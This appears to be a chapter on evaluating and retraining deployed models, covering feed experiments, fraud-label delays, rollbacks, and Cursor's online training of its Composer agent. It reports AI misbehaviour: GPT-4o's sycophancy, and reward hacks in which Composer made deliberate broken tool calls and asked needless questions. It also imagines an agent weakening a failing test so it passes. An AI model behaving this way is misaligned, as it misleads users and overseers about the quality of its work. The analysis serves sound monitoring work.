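A holdout of viewers can't show how publishers respond to a feed. If publishers write more lurid headlines to suit the main feed, people in the holdout group see them too, so the difference between the groups understates the harm. Hohnhold and colleagues noted the same limitation at Google, where experiments on users could not measure how advertisers would react.

Meta addressed it by randomising the people who post. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Facebook showed more posts from a random 2% of creators to their followers. Compared with another 2%, these creators received 26% more likes and 9% more comments, and posted 0.19% more. Some creators responded much more than others. When the team split them by one important characteristic,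 posting rose by about 1.5% (±1.1 points) in one group and 0.11% in the other.

To find the responsive creators, the team trained one model to predict posting among those who got the extra exposure and another among those who didn't. The difference between the two predictions estimates how much a given creator would respond. A third model learned to predict that difference, and Facebook used its scores in ranking.

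Facebook gave a small holdout of creators the average score, so that the ranking neither favoured nor penalised them. The engineers could retrain the model on this group's data without distortion from the ranking, and they found weekly retraining reasonable. The holdout also showed when the model had stopped being useful. As described, the score rewards creators for posting more, so a prolific source of clickbait could do well. Lada and colleagues suggest extending the score to include the quality of posts.

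More recent work tries to measure satisfaction more directly. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a video recommender that learns from users' survey answers. In a test on 5.1% of the main traffic, watch time, LT7 and survey satisfaction all rose. Despite LT7's faults, its rise is more informative than the rise in survey satisfaction, because a model trained on survey answers should be expected to improve them. A team that trains on one measure therefore needs a different one as a guardrail.

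*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest of a model that predicts whether people will return to images they have saved. Each group had about 12 million users. Return visits within seven days rose more than same-day return visits, which a test of immediate clicks would not have shown.

*Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports on filters that remove outdated items from a feed. User complaints about such items were too rare to determine the result of any single test, so the team measured staleness by rating a sample of items each week. In a separate experiment, it measured the effect on users by switching the filters off for a holdout group for two months. People with the filters dismissed 0.16% fewer items and engaged positively 0.26% more. Both effects are small, but their confidence intervals exclude zero.

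### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, passed this kind of testing and still went badly wrong. The update, released in April 2025, made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI's unusually full account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This could be dangerous for someone in distress.

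OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each, it trained the model with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate responses. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

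Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest response. If users' ratings count for 40% of the total, the honest response scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours the flattering one.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline tests, including behavioural ones, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Such A/B tests drew on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the release test relied partly on the same signal as the training. If people rate flattery highly, a more flattering model will score better in both training and the release test.

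Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Several were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported flattery as a problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its *Model Spec*, its guidelines for model behavior, discourages it. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI released the model on the strength of its positive metrics, despite the testers' unease.

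OpenAI began releasing the model on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. It also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

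The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over its testers. OpenAI largely agreed. It promised to block releases for problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality, even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measurement or a tester's impression. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an optional early trial, and announce even subtle updates.

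### What OpenAI has measured since

By August 2025, OpenAI was scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users. The measurement on real traffic is a valuable addition, but if the graders in these tests miss the same kinds of sycophancy as the training score, the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

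*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of chatbots, found a smaller change. ChatGPT with GPT-5 flattered less and pushed back more than with GPT-4o, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The researchers also compared their October 2025 tests of GPT-5, run through OpenAI's API, with another team's from August. GPT-5's behaviour had completely reversed, while GPT-4o's was about the same. One good result at launch may therefore be weak evidence about the model people use two months later.

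OpenAI later measured some of the problems that its release process had not covered in April. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* included a new test for emotional reliance. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of what it wanted in sensitive conversations.

Widely used models can still be sycophantic. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them with a simulated user who presses for a preferred answer over five messages. A judge model looked for sycophancy in 390 scenarios. In another 110, it checked whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings accurately and respected the user's choices. With ordinary instructions, between 26.2% and 64.4% of the sycophancy conversations contained a failure, depending on the model. These rates don't estimate everyday behaviour, because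 the researchers favoured difficult scenarios. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed most of them.

The researchers then changed the instructions. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the results were:

| Instructions | Sycophancy failures | Failures to respond properly to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
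| Put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Balance accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

A release gate that tested only sycophancy would approve the model in the second row, which is far more likely to ignore or distort what a distressed person has said. The balanced instructions did well on both measures, but Pulipaka and colleagues tuned them against their own scoring rules, so they may work less well elsewhere. The researchers also advise against using their judge as a training reward, because a model would learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

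### Problems that nobody is measuring

A guardrail protects only against problems that someone thought to name. The GPT-4o case suggests that naming a problem is not enough without a test that can block a release, because OpenAI had named sycophancy in its Model Spec but had no such test for it.

One remedy is to let expert testers block a release even when no metric supports their objection. In April 2025, testers were the only check that gave OpenAI any warning, but the warning was vague, and OpenAI has not said how often similar concerns prove groundless. Suppose one update in 20 is bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad updates and 10% of the good ones. In 100 updates they would object to four bad ones and nine or ten good ones, so about 30% of their objections would be right. A developer that releases five major updates a year can easily tolerate a few unnecessary delays. At those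 rates, a coding agent with a new snapshot every five hours would have about 19 releases blocked a month, even if people could test them all. Its developer could instead have experts test one snapshot a week, and accept that users might have a bad one for several days before the test.

Broader behavioural tests scale better. Williams and colleagues developed a replay method that can search a new model's responses for problems that have no name yet. They point out that when the test uses real conversations, coverage depends largely on whether the sample is large enough and whether the audit can recognise a problem when it appears. An auditing model that rates flattering responses highly, for example, would not recognise flattery as a problem.

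Running more tests also raises more false alarms, just as checking a canary release repeatedly does. The developer can set a stricter threshold for raising an alarm, which misses more real problems, or have someone read the flagged responses before deciding what to do.

OpenAI also searches past conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened, then has a model look for anything ChatGPT did to cause it. These conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain departures from the Model Spec. The method needs no list of known faults, and OpenAI doesn't train on the mood itself. But it seems poorly suited to detecting flattery, because flattery usually improves the user's mood.

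Tests still miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how a model trained for long tasks failed during a limited trial with employees, in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused the employees' access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. The trial served as an open-ended check and exposed far fewer people than the GPT-4o release had.

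Slower outcome measures can detect a problem that nobody has identified, provided it eventually makes people leave or complain. Facebook's long experiment detected the harm from clickbait this way, between one month and two years after the change. It is doubtful that retention would have exposed GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so nobody knows whether users would have tired of it, and some might have come back more often because they enjoyed the praise.

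To detect harm that people enjoy, a developer would need to measure something other than enjoyment. It could keep a holdout group on the older model and, a month later, ask that group and users of the updated model whether they regret a decision they made on the model's advice. By then, an agent that updates every five hours would have trained on about 144 more batches of feedback.

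## Outcomes that arrive late, never arrive, or are shaped by the model

Fraud teams have worked with slow feedback for years. A cardholder may take weeks to notice a fraudulent payment on a statement and dispute it. If the model blocked the payment, there is no dispute, and the team usually doesn't learn whether the payment was fraudulent. Criminals also change their methods while the team waits. So a fraud team can't measure accuracy by counting this week's correct decisions. Developers who train agents on users' reactions face some of the same problems.

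### Why recent results mislead

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Manapat explained how Stripe allowed for the delay in receiving disputes. To launch a model on December 31, the team would train it on payments from January to September and test it on October's. They left out the last 60 days because many disputes over those payments had yet to arrive, so the newest test payments were two months old at launch.

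Including recent payments makes fraud look rarer than it is, because cardholders have not yet disputed all the fraudulent ones. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and cardholders dispute 30 of those within a week. A team that checked after a week would measure a fraud rate 70% too low. In its guide for merchants, Stripe records when each query ran, because the number of disputes over a given day's payments keeps rising.

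Some wrong labels are never corrected. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) explains that card companies treat a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a set time, such as a month. If a cardholder overlooks a fraudulent payment, it enters the training data as genuine.

Waiting for better labels can leave a model out of date, because fraud can change a lot in two months. Lin and Wang (2026) report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times more abusive free trials from November 2025 to February 2026. According to *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, ByteByteGo's recent summary of Stripe's public accounts, retraining the same model on newer payments raises its *recall*, the share of all fraud it catches, by up to half a percentage point per month. At that rate, a 60-day wait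 could lower recall by up to one percentage point.

Blocked payments can harm retraining more than late disputes do. Manapat described training a second fraud model a year after the first, with the same method and the same amount of data. It did much worse, both in tests and in service, because the first model had blocked much of the fraud and the second had little of that fraud to learn from. Manapat said that criminals changing their methods could not account for such a large drop.

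Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 frauds, and the current model blocks 800 that use a well-known trick. The next model trains on the other 200 and may never learn the trick. If it replaces the current model, frauds that use the trick could start to succeed.

### Separate models for fast and slow labels

Analysts can provide some labels quickly. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) describes a system in which a model ranks each day's payments by risk and analysts phone the cardholders about the riskiest ones. The paper assumes that analysts can check 100 payments a day and that labels for all the others, about 160,000 a day, arrive after a week. The payments have already gone through, so most outcomes are late but not missing.

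The two sets of labels differ in their share of fraud as well as their speed. Typically, more than half of the payments the analysts checked were fraudulent, compared with about 0.2% of all payments. The model also chose which payments they checked. A new model trained only on those cases learns to tell fraud from legitimate payments that look like fraud, and may do badly on ordinary payments. But if the team pools all the labels, the analysts' 700 labels from the past week have little influence beside 16 days of delayed labels.

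Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one model on each set and averaged their estimates:

P(fraud) = (P_analyst + P_delayed) / 2.

If the first model gives a payment a 90% chance of being fraudulent and the second gives it 30%, the combined estimate is 60%. The researchers tested this on real card payments and measured what share of the 100 daily alerts were fraudulent:

| Training method | 2013 data | 2014 data |
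|---|---|---|
| Analyst labels only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Delayed labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Both, pooled in one model | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Both, in separate models | 69.7% | 65.7% |

On the 2013 data, analysts making the same 100 checks a day would find about 70 frauds instead of 56. The researchers also joined payments from different times of year to create a sudden change. In the month after the change, separate models did better than the pooled one in all three tests. In the hardest test, they scored 59.4% and the pooled model scored 39.1%.

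The measure is narrow, though. The 2013 data contained about 304 frauds a day, so even 70 correct alerts covered less than a quarter of them. A week is also short next to Stripe's 60-day delay. With a longer delay, the slow model would be more out of date, and the team might want to rely more on the analysts. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a version that replaces the equal average with an adjustable weight.

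Analysts who check only the riskiest payments won't discover a new kind of fraud that the model scores as safe. Soemers, Brys and colleagues argue in *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* that a team must investigate some payments mainly to improve its models. In 2015, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought investigators would not agree to check many uninteresting payments.

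Random checks would waste most of the analysts' time. If they spent five of their 100 daily checks on random payments, and 0.2% of payments were fraudulent, they would find one fraud every 100 days on average. Checking payments that the model classifies with low confidence should provide much more useful training data.

### Letting some risky payments through

To learn about blocked payments, a company can let a small random share of them through and wait for disputes. Manapat described releasing 5%.

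Suppose a model scores 20,000 payments above the blocking threshold. The system lets 1,000 of them through at random, and 700 turn out to be fraudulent. The model's *precision*, the share of payments above the threshold that are fraudulent, is about 70%, with a margin of error of about three points. Each released payment represents 20 payments above the threshold, so the 20,000 probably include about 14,000 frauds. If disputes reveal another 2,000 frauds below the threshold, the model's recall is 14,000/16,000, or about 88%.

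The team can use the same factor in training by giving each released payment a weight of 20. This restores the missing kinds of fraud to the training data in roughly the right proportion.

The experiment lets through 700 frauds that the system would otherwise have stopped. At $50 each, they cost $35,000, before any dispute fees. In return, the company gets its estimates, and 300 legitimate customers can complete their purchases. Merchants normally bear the loss when a cardholder disputes a payment, so a payments company would have to decide whether to compensate them for its experiment. Manapat suggested treating these losses as a budget, such as $10,000 a month.

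The company can use that budget better by releasing more of the payments it is unsure about. With a threshold of 50, a payment that scores 51 is borderline, but one that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommended releasing many payments near the threshold and perhaps only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 of those with the highest scores. The company then weights each released payment by 1/p, where p was its probability of release. Suppose the system releases a legitimate payment that had a 25% chance of release and a fraudulent one that had a 20% chance. Their weights are 4 and 5, so the estimated precision is 5/9, or 56%. A useful estimate would need many more payments.

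As long as the team logged each probability, it can use the same records to test other thresholds and any number of new models, whereas an A/B test covers only the versions it runs.

Very low release rates make the estimates unstable. A fraud released with a probability of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000 frauds. In the earlier example, that one payment would raise the estimated total from 16,000 to 26,000. Manapat's team calculated precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, and the figures jumped whenever such a payment entered or left it.

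The method also assumes that payments are independent, but criminals often try a declined card again. If each attempt had a separate 5% chance of being let through, a criminal who tried ten times would have a 40% chance of at least one success. Manapat therefore recommended making one decision per checkout session and applying it to every attempt.

Random release does not shorten the delay, because disputes over released payments also take weeks to arrive. ByteByteGo reports that Stripe still estimates what would have happened to the payments it blocked, using proprietary methods it developed.

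### Recommenders that choose their own training data

A recommender may get a click within seconds, but only on an item it showed. Manapat's method came from earlier work at Microsoft and Facebook on advertising, where each new model learns from clicks on ads that an older model selected.

Suppose 8% of viewers would click on a certain video, but it gets only one click in its first 50 showings. About one such video in 12 would do that badly by chance. The model estimates a click rate of 2% and instead shows another video with a rate of 5%. The first video then gets no more showings, so the estimate stays wrong however often the company retrains the model.

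The usual remedy is *exploration traffic*, a small share of showings in which the system chooses items partly at random. A feed with a million showings a day might give 1% of them to random choices among 200 videos, so each video would get about 50 random showings a day. After ten days, the underrated video would have about 500 showings and 40 clicks, enough to correct the mistake. If random choices get clicks 2% of the time and the model's choices 5%, the feed loses 300 of the 50,000 clicks it would get each day without exploration.

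Showing random items costs much less than letting fraud through. But a large site may have millions of items, and from 10,000 random showings spread over all of them, the team would learn almost nothing about each one. It makes more sense to choose randomly among items that the model already rates as plausible, much as a payments company releases more payments near its threshold. The team can again give each response a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability that the system showed that item.

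Exploration gives a model fairer data about clicks, but it doesn't stop a feed trained on clicks from drifting towards clickbait.

Cursor's code-suggestion model, Tab, also affects which outcomes it gets to see. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the developer accepts, −0.25 for one the developer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

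0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does better by withholding a suggestion when p is below 25%, and nobody learns whether the developer would have accepted it.

After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that developers accepted rose by 28%. ZenML points out that this share would rise even if no suggestion improved, because the model now leaves out its weakest ones. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. That is still useful, because developers got about as much help with fewer interruptions.

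### How Cursor trains Composer on real use

In March 2026, Cursor described using the same approach for Composer, its coding agent. Its software records how people respond to the current snapshot and converts their responses into rewards. The rewards are noisy, so Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions in each cycle. It then calculates how to adjust the weights and runs the new snapshot through its test suites, including CursorBench. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the snapshot. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

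Jackson and colleagues prefer real use because simulating a programmer is much harder than simulating a computer. Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, gives another reason in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*: models can sometimes detect that a training environment is fake, and then try tricks to get a better reward.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, Cursor reported three improvements:

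| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

All the measures improved modestly. Cursor does not give the original rates, the number of users or the margins of error. The first two measures may also overlap with the training reward, which would make the gains less informative. Cursor has since moved on to Composer 2 and then Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

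### Two reward hacks

*Reward hacking* means earning a high training reward in a way the designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two examples in Composer.

The first involved the tool calls that Composer makes to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward.

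Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task. An honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If Composer makes a broken call instead, Cursor discards the example without a penalty. A discarded example can't directly encourage more broken calls, but training makes the penalised attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, other responses, including broken calls, become more likely. AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) similarly describes the behaviour as the easiest one for training to find, which doesn't require the model to know it is cheating.

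Discarding those examples left Cursor with missing outcomes, much like those of blocked payments. In both cases, the model's action determines whether the team records a result. But Cursor already knew that a broken call was a failure, so it didn't need a random experiment to learn the missing outcomes. It fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as negative.

In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the share of interactions with an edit would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise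 the share.

Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula, but one could work by adding a small penalty for needless questions. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1, and a question scores 0. Composer would then ask whenever its chance of a good edit was below 50%, even if the request was clear. If a needless question scored −0.3 instead, Composer would do better to edit whenever that chance was above 35%.

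The share of edits that users keep would not have revealed this hack. Suppose users keep 72 of Composer's 80 routine edits and 8 of its 20 risky ones, or 80% overall. If Composer asks questions instead of making the risky edits, the share rises to 90%, but users lose eight edits they would have kept. A team therefore needs to track how often the agent makes edits as well as how often users keep them. Similarly, counting discarded examples could have revealed the broken tool calls.

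### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk when training on real use, but also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, cheating just raises the model's score, whereas real users want their work done and will react if it isn't. If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model, and Cursor can use each case of cheating to find and fix a fault.

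This argument depends on how well the reward captures what users want, and users also reward what merely pleases them. OpenAI had this problem when it trained GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up ratings. A coding agent such as Composer could have a similar problem if a user asked it to fix a failing test and it weakened the test until the program passed. The user would see a pass and keep the edit, so the agent would be rewarded. If a customer found the bug six weeks later, probably nobody would connect it to that session. A disputed payment is easier to trace because the fraud team can match the transaction record to the model's decision.

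Composer's history gives the argument limited support. Cursor found the second hack by watching the edit rate, but Jackson and colleagues don't say how Cursor found the first. Developers can also catch cheating in simulations. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* describes two cases from training that Cursor's monitoring tools caught. In one, the model recovered a deleted piece of code from a leftover cache. In the other, it decompiled a Java program to work out how a missing library behaved.

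Users are probably good at exposing cheating that stops them from finishing their work, such as a broken tool call. They are less likely to notice faulty results that look finished. To find those, Cursor could have experts review a random sample of the edits that users kept. If 30 out of 1,000 contained a serious hidden fault, the estimated rate would be 3%, with a margin of error of about one point. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take more than 300 hours, so Cursor could not repeat them for every snapshot.

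Cursor could also use slow outcomes, as fraud teams do, and check after a month whether someone had to remove or repair the code. That would be too late for training a snapshot that lasts five hours, but it would show whether the quick reward predicts what happens to the code later. If the reward began to predict this less well, Cursor would know to change it.

Random release may also have an equivalent for AI agents. In 1% of the cases where Composer would have asked a question, Cursor could have it make the edit in a separate copy of the code and let the user judge the result. This would show how often the questions were unnecessary. But a developer should not use the same method to learn about refusals, because letting through 5% of the malware requests that an agent would normally refuse could help real attackers.

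### Longer tasks

When Cursor described the system, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer in the background and users to check in every few hours or less often. Feedback would be rarer but clearer, because users would judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

Fewer outcomes make the average reward less certain. If each task takes ten times as long and the agent completes a tenth as many, the margin of error grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, unless clearer feedback makes up for it. Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which action caused the outcome. If an agent takes 200 steps and the user rejects the result because of one bad step, a single negative reward may discourage the other 199 as well.

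A complete result can also be hard to judge. A user who returns after six hours to find 3,000 changed lines may read only the agent's summary and reward poor work because the summary is convincing.

Long tasks can also run longer than the five-hour cycle. If a task takes eight hours, Cursor will probably have replaced the snapshot that started it before the user responds. Cursor tries to avoid training on an older snapshot's data, but some delay is tolerable. Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks helped train Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that their simulated training let the weights change while a session was running. This might have reduced learning by a few percent, but it kept the computers busy. But those sessions lasted minutes, and a background task might outlast several snapshots.

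If Cursor uses only the feedback that arrives within five hours, its data will include too many easy tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent succeeds at 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Its true success rate is 70%. If 90% of the easy tasks but only 30% of the hard ones have received feedback after five hours, the measured rate is 80%. The newest data makes the model look better than it is, as it does with recent payments that customers have not yet disputed. Cursor could wait for feedback on the slower tasks, but then more of its training data would come from model snapshots it had already replaced.

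## Rolling back a model and the data it has affected

A *rollback* returns a service to an earlier snapshot that worked. When a model retrains every night, the fault can return after a rollback, because the next training run may start from the faulty version or learn from the data that caused the fault.

Suppose a recommender trains at midnight on the day that has just ended. At 3 p.m. on Monday, a change to the app breaks one of its features, and an engineer notices at 3 p.m. on Wednesday. The snapshots from early Tuesday and early Wednesday have both learned from bad data. The team then has to:

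1. stop promotions, so that no new snapshot goes into service
2. serve the last good snapshot, which is Monday's
3. work out when the fault began
4. exclude the affected data, or repair it
5. restart training from a clean snapshot
6. replay the rest of the data in order, then test and release the result

### Restoring service

The team has to stop promotions before restoring Monday's snapshot. If the nightly job were left running, it would train from Wednesday's faulty snapshot and release the result at midnight, replacing the restored model.

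Pinterest's version numbers let engineers pick an earlier snapshot and roll back through a visual interface. Mudgal adds that Pinterest records the settings of each training run so that engineers can repeat it. Uber's automatic rollback returns to the last known good version, but that version can still contain the fault. In the example, an automatic rollback during Wednesday's release would restore Tuesday's snapshot, which passed its tests despite having learned from nine hours of bad data.

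A team therefore needs to keep snapshots for longer than its faults can take to find. The missing fares at Uber went unnoticed for 45 days, so a team that kept only the last 30 daily snapshots would have had none from before the fault began.

Restoring an old snapshot of the model isn't always enough. If an input feature is still broken, the restored snapshot will receive bad inputs too. Meta has automatic measures that keep abnormal features out of production. Where a system computes part of its output in advance, as Pinterest does for ads, the team also has to restore the precomputed lists that match the snapshot.

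### The cost of an old snapshot

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that sent new weights for users and items to its live servers about once a minute but saved snapshots of its training servers only once a day. The snapshots were for recovering from machine failures, and a restored server lost any updates made since the last one. With 1,000 servers and 15 million daily users, about one server would fail every ten days, and each failure would lose a day of updates for 15,000 users. The team saw almost no loss of quality.

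Undoing bad learning by returning the whole model to yesterday's snapshot also discards a day of updates from all 15 million users. The harm from losing recent updates varies a lot. In a week-long live test on one of ByteDance's ads models, online training gave an AUC 14–18% higher than batch training. On a public ads dataset, sending updates every 30 minutes instead of every five hours raised AUC only from 79.66% to 79.80%.

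In fraud detection, the cost of rolling back a model depends on what criminals are doing that day. ByteByteGo's figure for Stripe, up to half a percentage point of recall per month, suggests that a two-day-old snapshot usually loses little. But suppose a new attack began on Tuesday, and Wednesday's snapshot learned from analysts' quick labels to block it. Rolling back to Monday's snapshot would let the attack through again. If criminals made 5,000 such payments a day at $50 each, every day on the old snapshot would cost $250,000.

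A *fallback* is a simpler substitute for the model, such as a few fixed rules or a small model that uses only the most dependable features. AWS's *Continuous deployment*, a checklist for machine-learning teams, treats it as an alternative to a rollback. Uber prepares a fallback plan for each rollout, and Pinterest keeps spare ads to show when its usual system can't supply any. A fraud team could serve Monday's snapshot and add a rule that declines a card after five failed attempts in an hour. The rule would annoy some customers who mistype their details, and criminals would eventually work around it, but the team might need it for only a day.

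A fallback is little use if it depends on the same broken feature as the main model. It also needs testing before an incident, perhaps in a shadow deployment, to catch problems such as blocking 5% of customers.

### How many snapshots a fault reaches

A simple estimate of exposure is

affected snapshots ≈ detection delay / retraining interval.

A fault found after 48 hours has reached two daily snapshots. At Cursor's five-hour interval, it has reached nine snapshots, or ten if it began late in a cycle. A fault found after 45 days would have reached 45 daily snapshots, or 216 at five-hour intervals.

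Faster detection helps both kinds of system, but it helps more when retraining is less frequent. Uber reports that regressions that once lasted for days now surface within hours. If a team finds a fault after six hours, a model retrained daily has a one-in-four chance of having trained on it, while an agent retrained every five hours has trained on it at least once.

The estimate counts snapshots but doesn't measure how badly each one behaves. It also assumes that the delay runs until the team restores a clean snapshot. If someone repairs the feature on Monday evening but nobody checks the model, Tuesday's snapshot still contains the fault, and every later snapshot is built on it. Retraining from scratch on the last 30 days of data avoids this, but data from the hours when the feature was broken stays in the training set for a month.

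To find when a fault began, engineers can compare hourly statistics for each feature, or test old snapshots on the same clean data. If they test the middle snapshot, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on, six tests are enough to search 45 snapshots. The search can fail if the fault comes and goes. It also finds only the first snapshot that is visibly worse, so it is safer to restart from a somewhat earlier one. Meta has a debugging toolkit, Hawkeye, for tracing bad predictions through data, features and models. In 2024 Meta said that advances in this kind of debugging had halved the time its engineers needed to find a cause.

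### Excluding data and training again

Meta's systems also monitor for abnormal changes in the labels that its ads models learn from, and automatically keep the models from training on the affected data. A team that finds the fault later has to decide how much data to exclude. It can drop everything since Monday afternoon, which is simple but wastes good data, or drop only the data from the affected cities, which keeps more but leaves the model with too few examples from those cities. If the raw logs still contain the correct values, recomputing the broken feature is better than either option.

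Training then restarts from Monday's snapshot and continues through the remaining data in order. The team should also restore the state of the *optimiser*, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights. An optimiser often stores running averages of past updates, and any left over from the faulty run will influence the new run.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows that such a replay can be exact for language models. During training, the system logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. To remove some examples, it returns to a snapshot from before the first of them and repeats the run, replacing them with blanks that have no effect on training. The results matched a separate run of the same procedure bit for bit, in models of up to 2.8 billion weights. The log took up 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one snapshot.

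The cost depends on where the bad examples are. In one test, removing 203 examples from late in the run meant repeating 41% of the training steps, while removing 20 from the start meant repeating all of them. If m bad examples fall at random places in the run, they divide it into m + 1 gaps of equal average length, and only the first gap needs no replay. The expected share to repeat is therefore

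m / (m + 1).

If training restarts from just before the first bad example, one bad example at a random point means repeating half the run on average, and 20 mean repeating about 95%. A feature that broke on Monday afternoon requires fairly little retraining, because all the damage comes after that. If an attacker has scattered bad data through six months of logs, almost all of the training would have to be repeated.

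The method works only if the developer kept the logs and snapshots from the beginning, and Abdullah X tested it only on single processors. A recommender team probably needs only a model that passes the release gate and was never trained on the bad data, not a bit-exact result.

Replaying stored data is harder for an agent like Composer. A restored click model can still learn from clicks recorded before the rollback, but Cursor's method works best when the training data comes from the model being trained. If Cursor went back nine snapshots, the stored interactions would all come from the versions it had just withdrawn. It would probably do better to discard two days of learning and collect new data.

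### What an agent has already done

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's *epistemic state* (its context, beliefs and accumulated information) from the *world state* (the changes it has made outside itself). Restoring the weights, like stopping a canary, leaves the world state unchanged, including any emails the agent has sent and code it has merged. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, it could not take back the advice that people had already followed.

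*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 agent tools into five classes, from tools that only read data to those whose effects nobody can reverse. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, 115 (57%) are in the irreversible class. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, 67 moved to a less reversible class and only six to a more reversible one.

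In their scheme, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state and the authority to write it back. It also requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a message from a public channel fails the last condition, because people may have read it.

Undoing an action can also destroy someone else's work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited it too, and restoring the saved copy removed both sets of changes. A three-way merge of the original, the agent's version and the current file kept the colleague's changes when they were in a separate paragraph, and did not go ahead when the edits overlapped. After 48 hours, later work will have built on many of the edits made by a bad snapshot.

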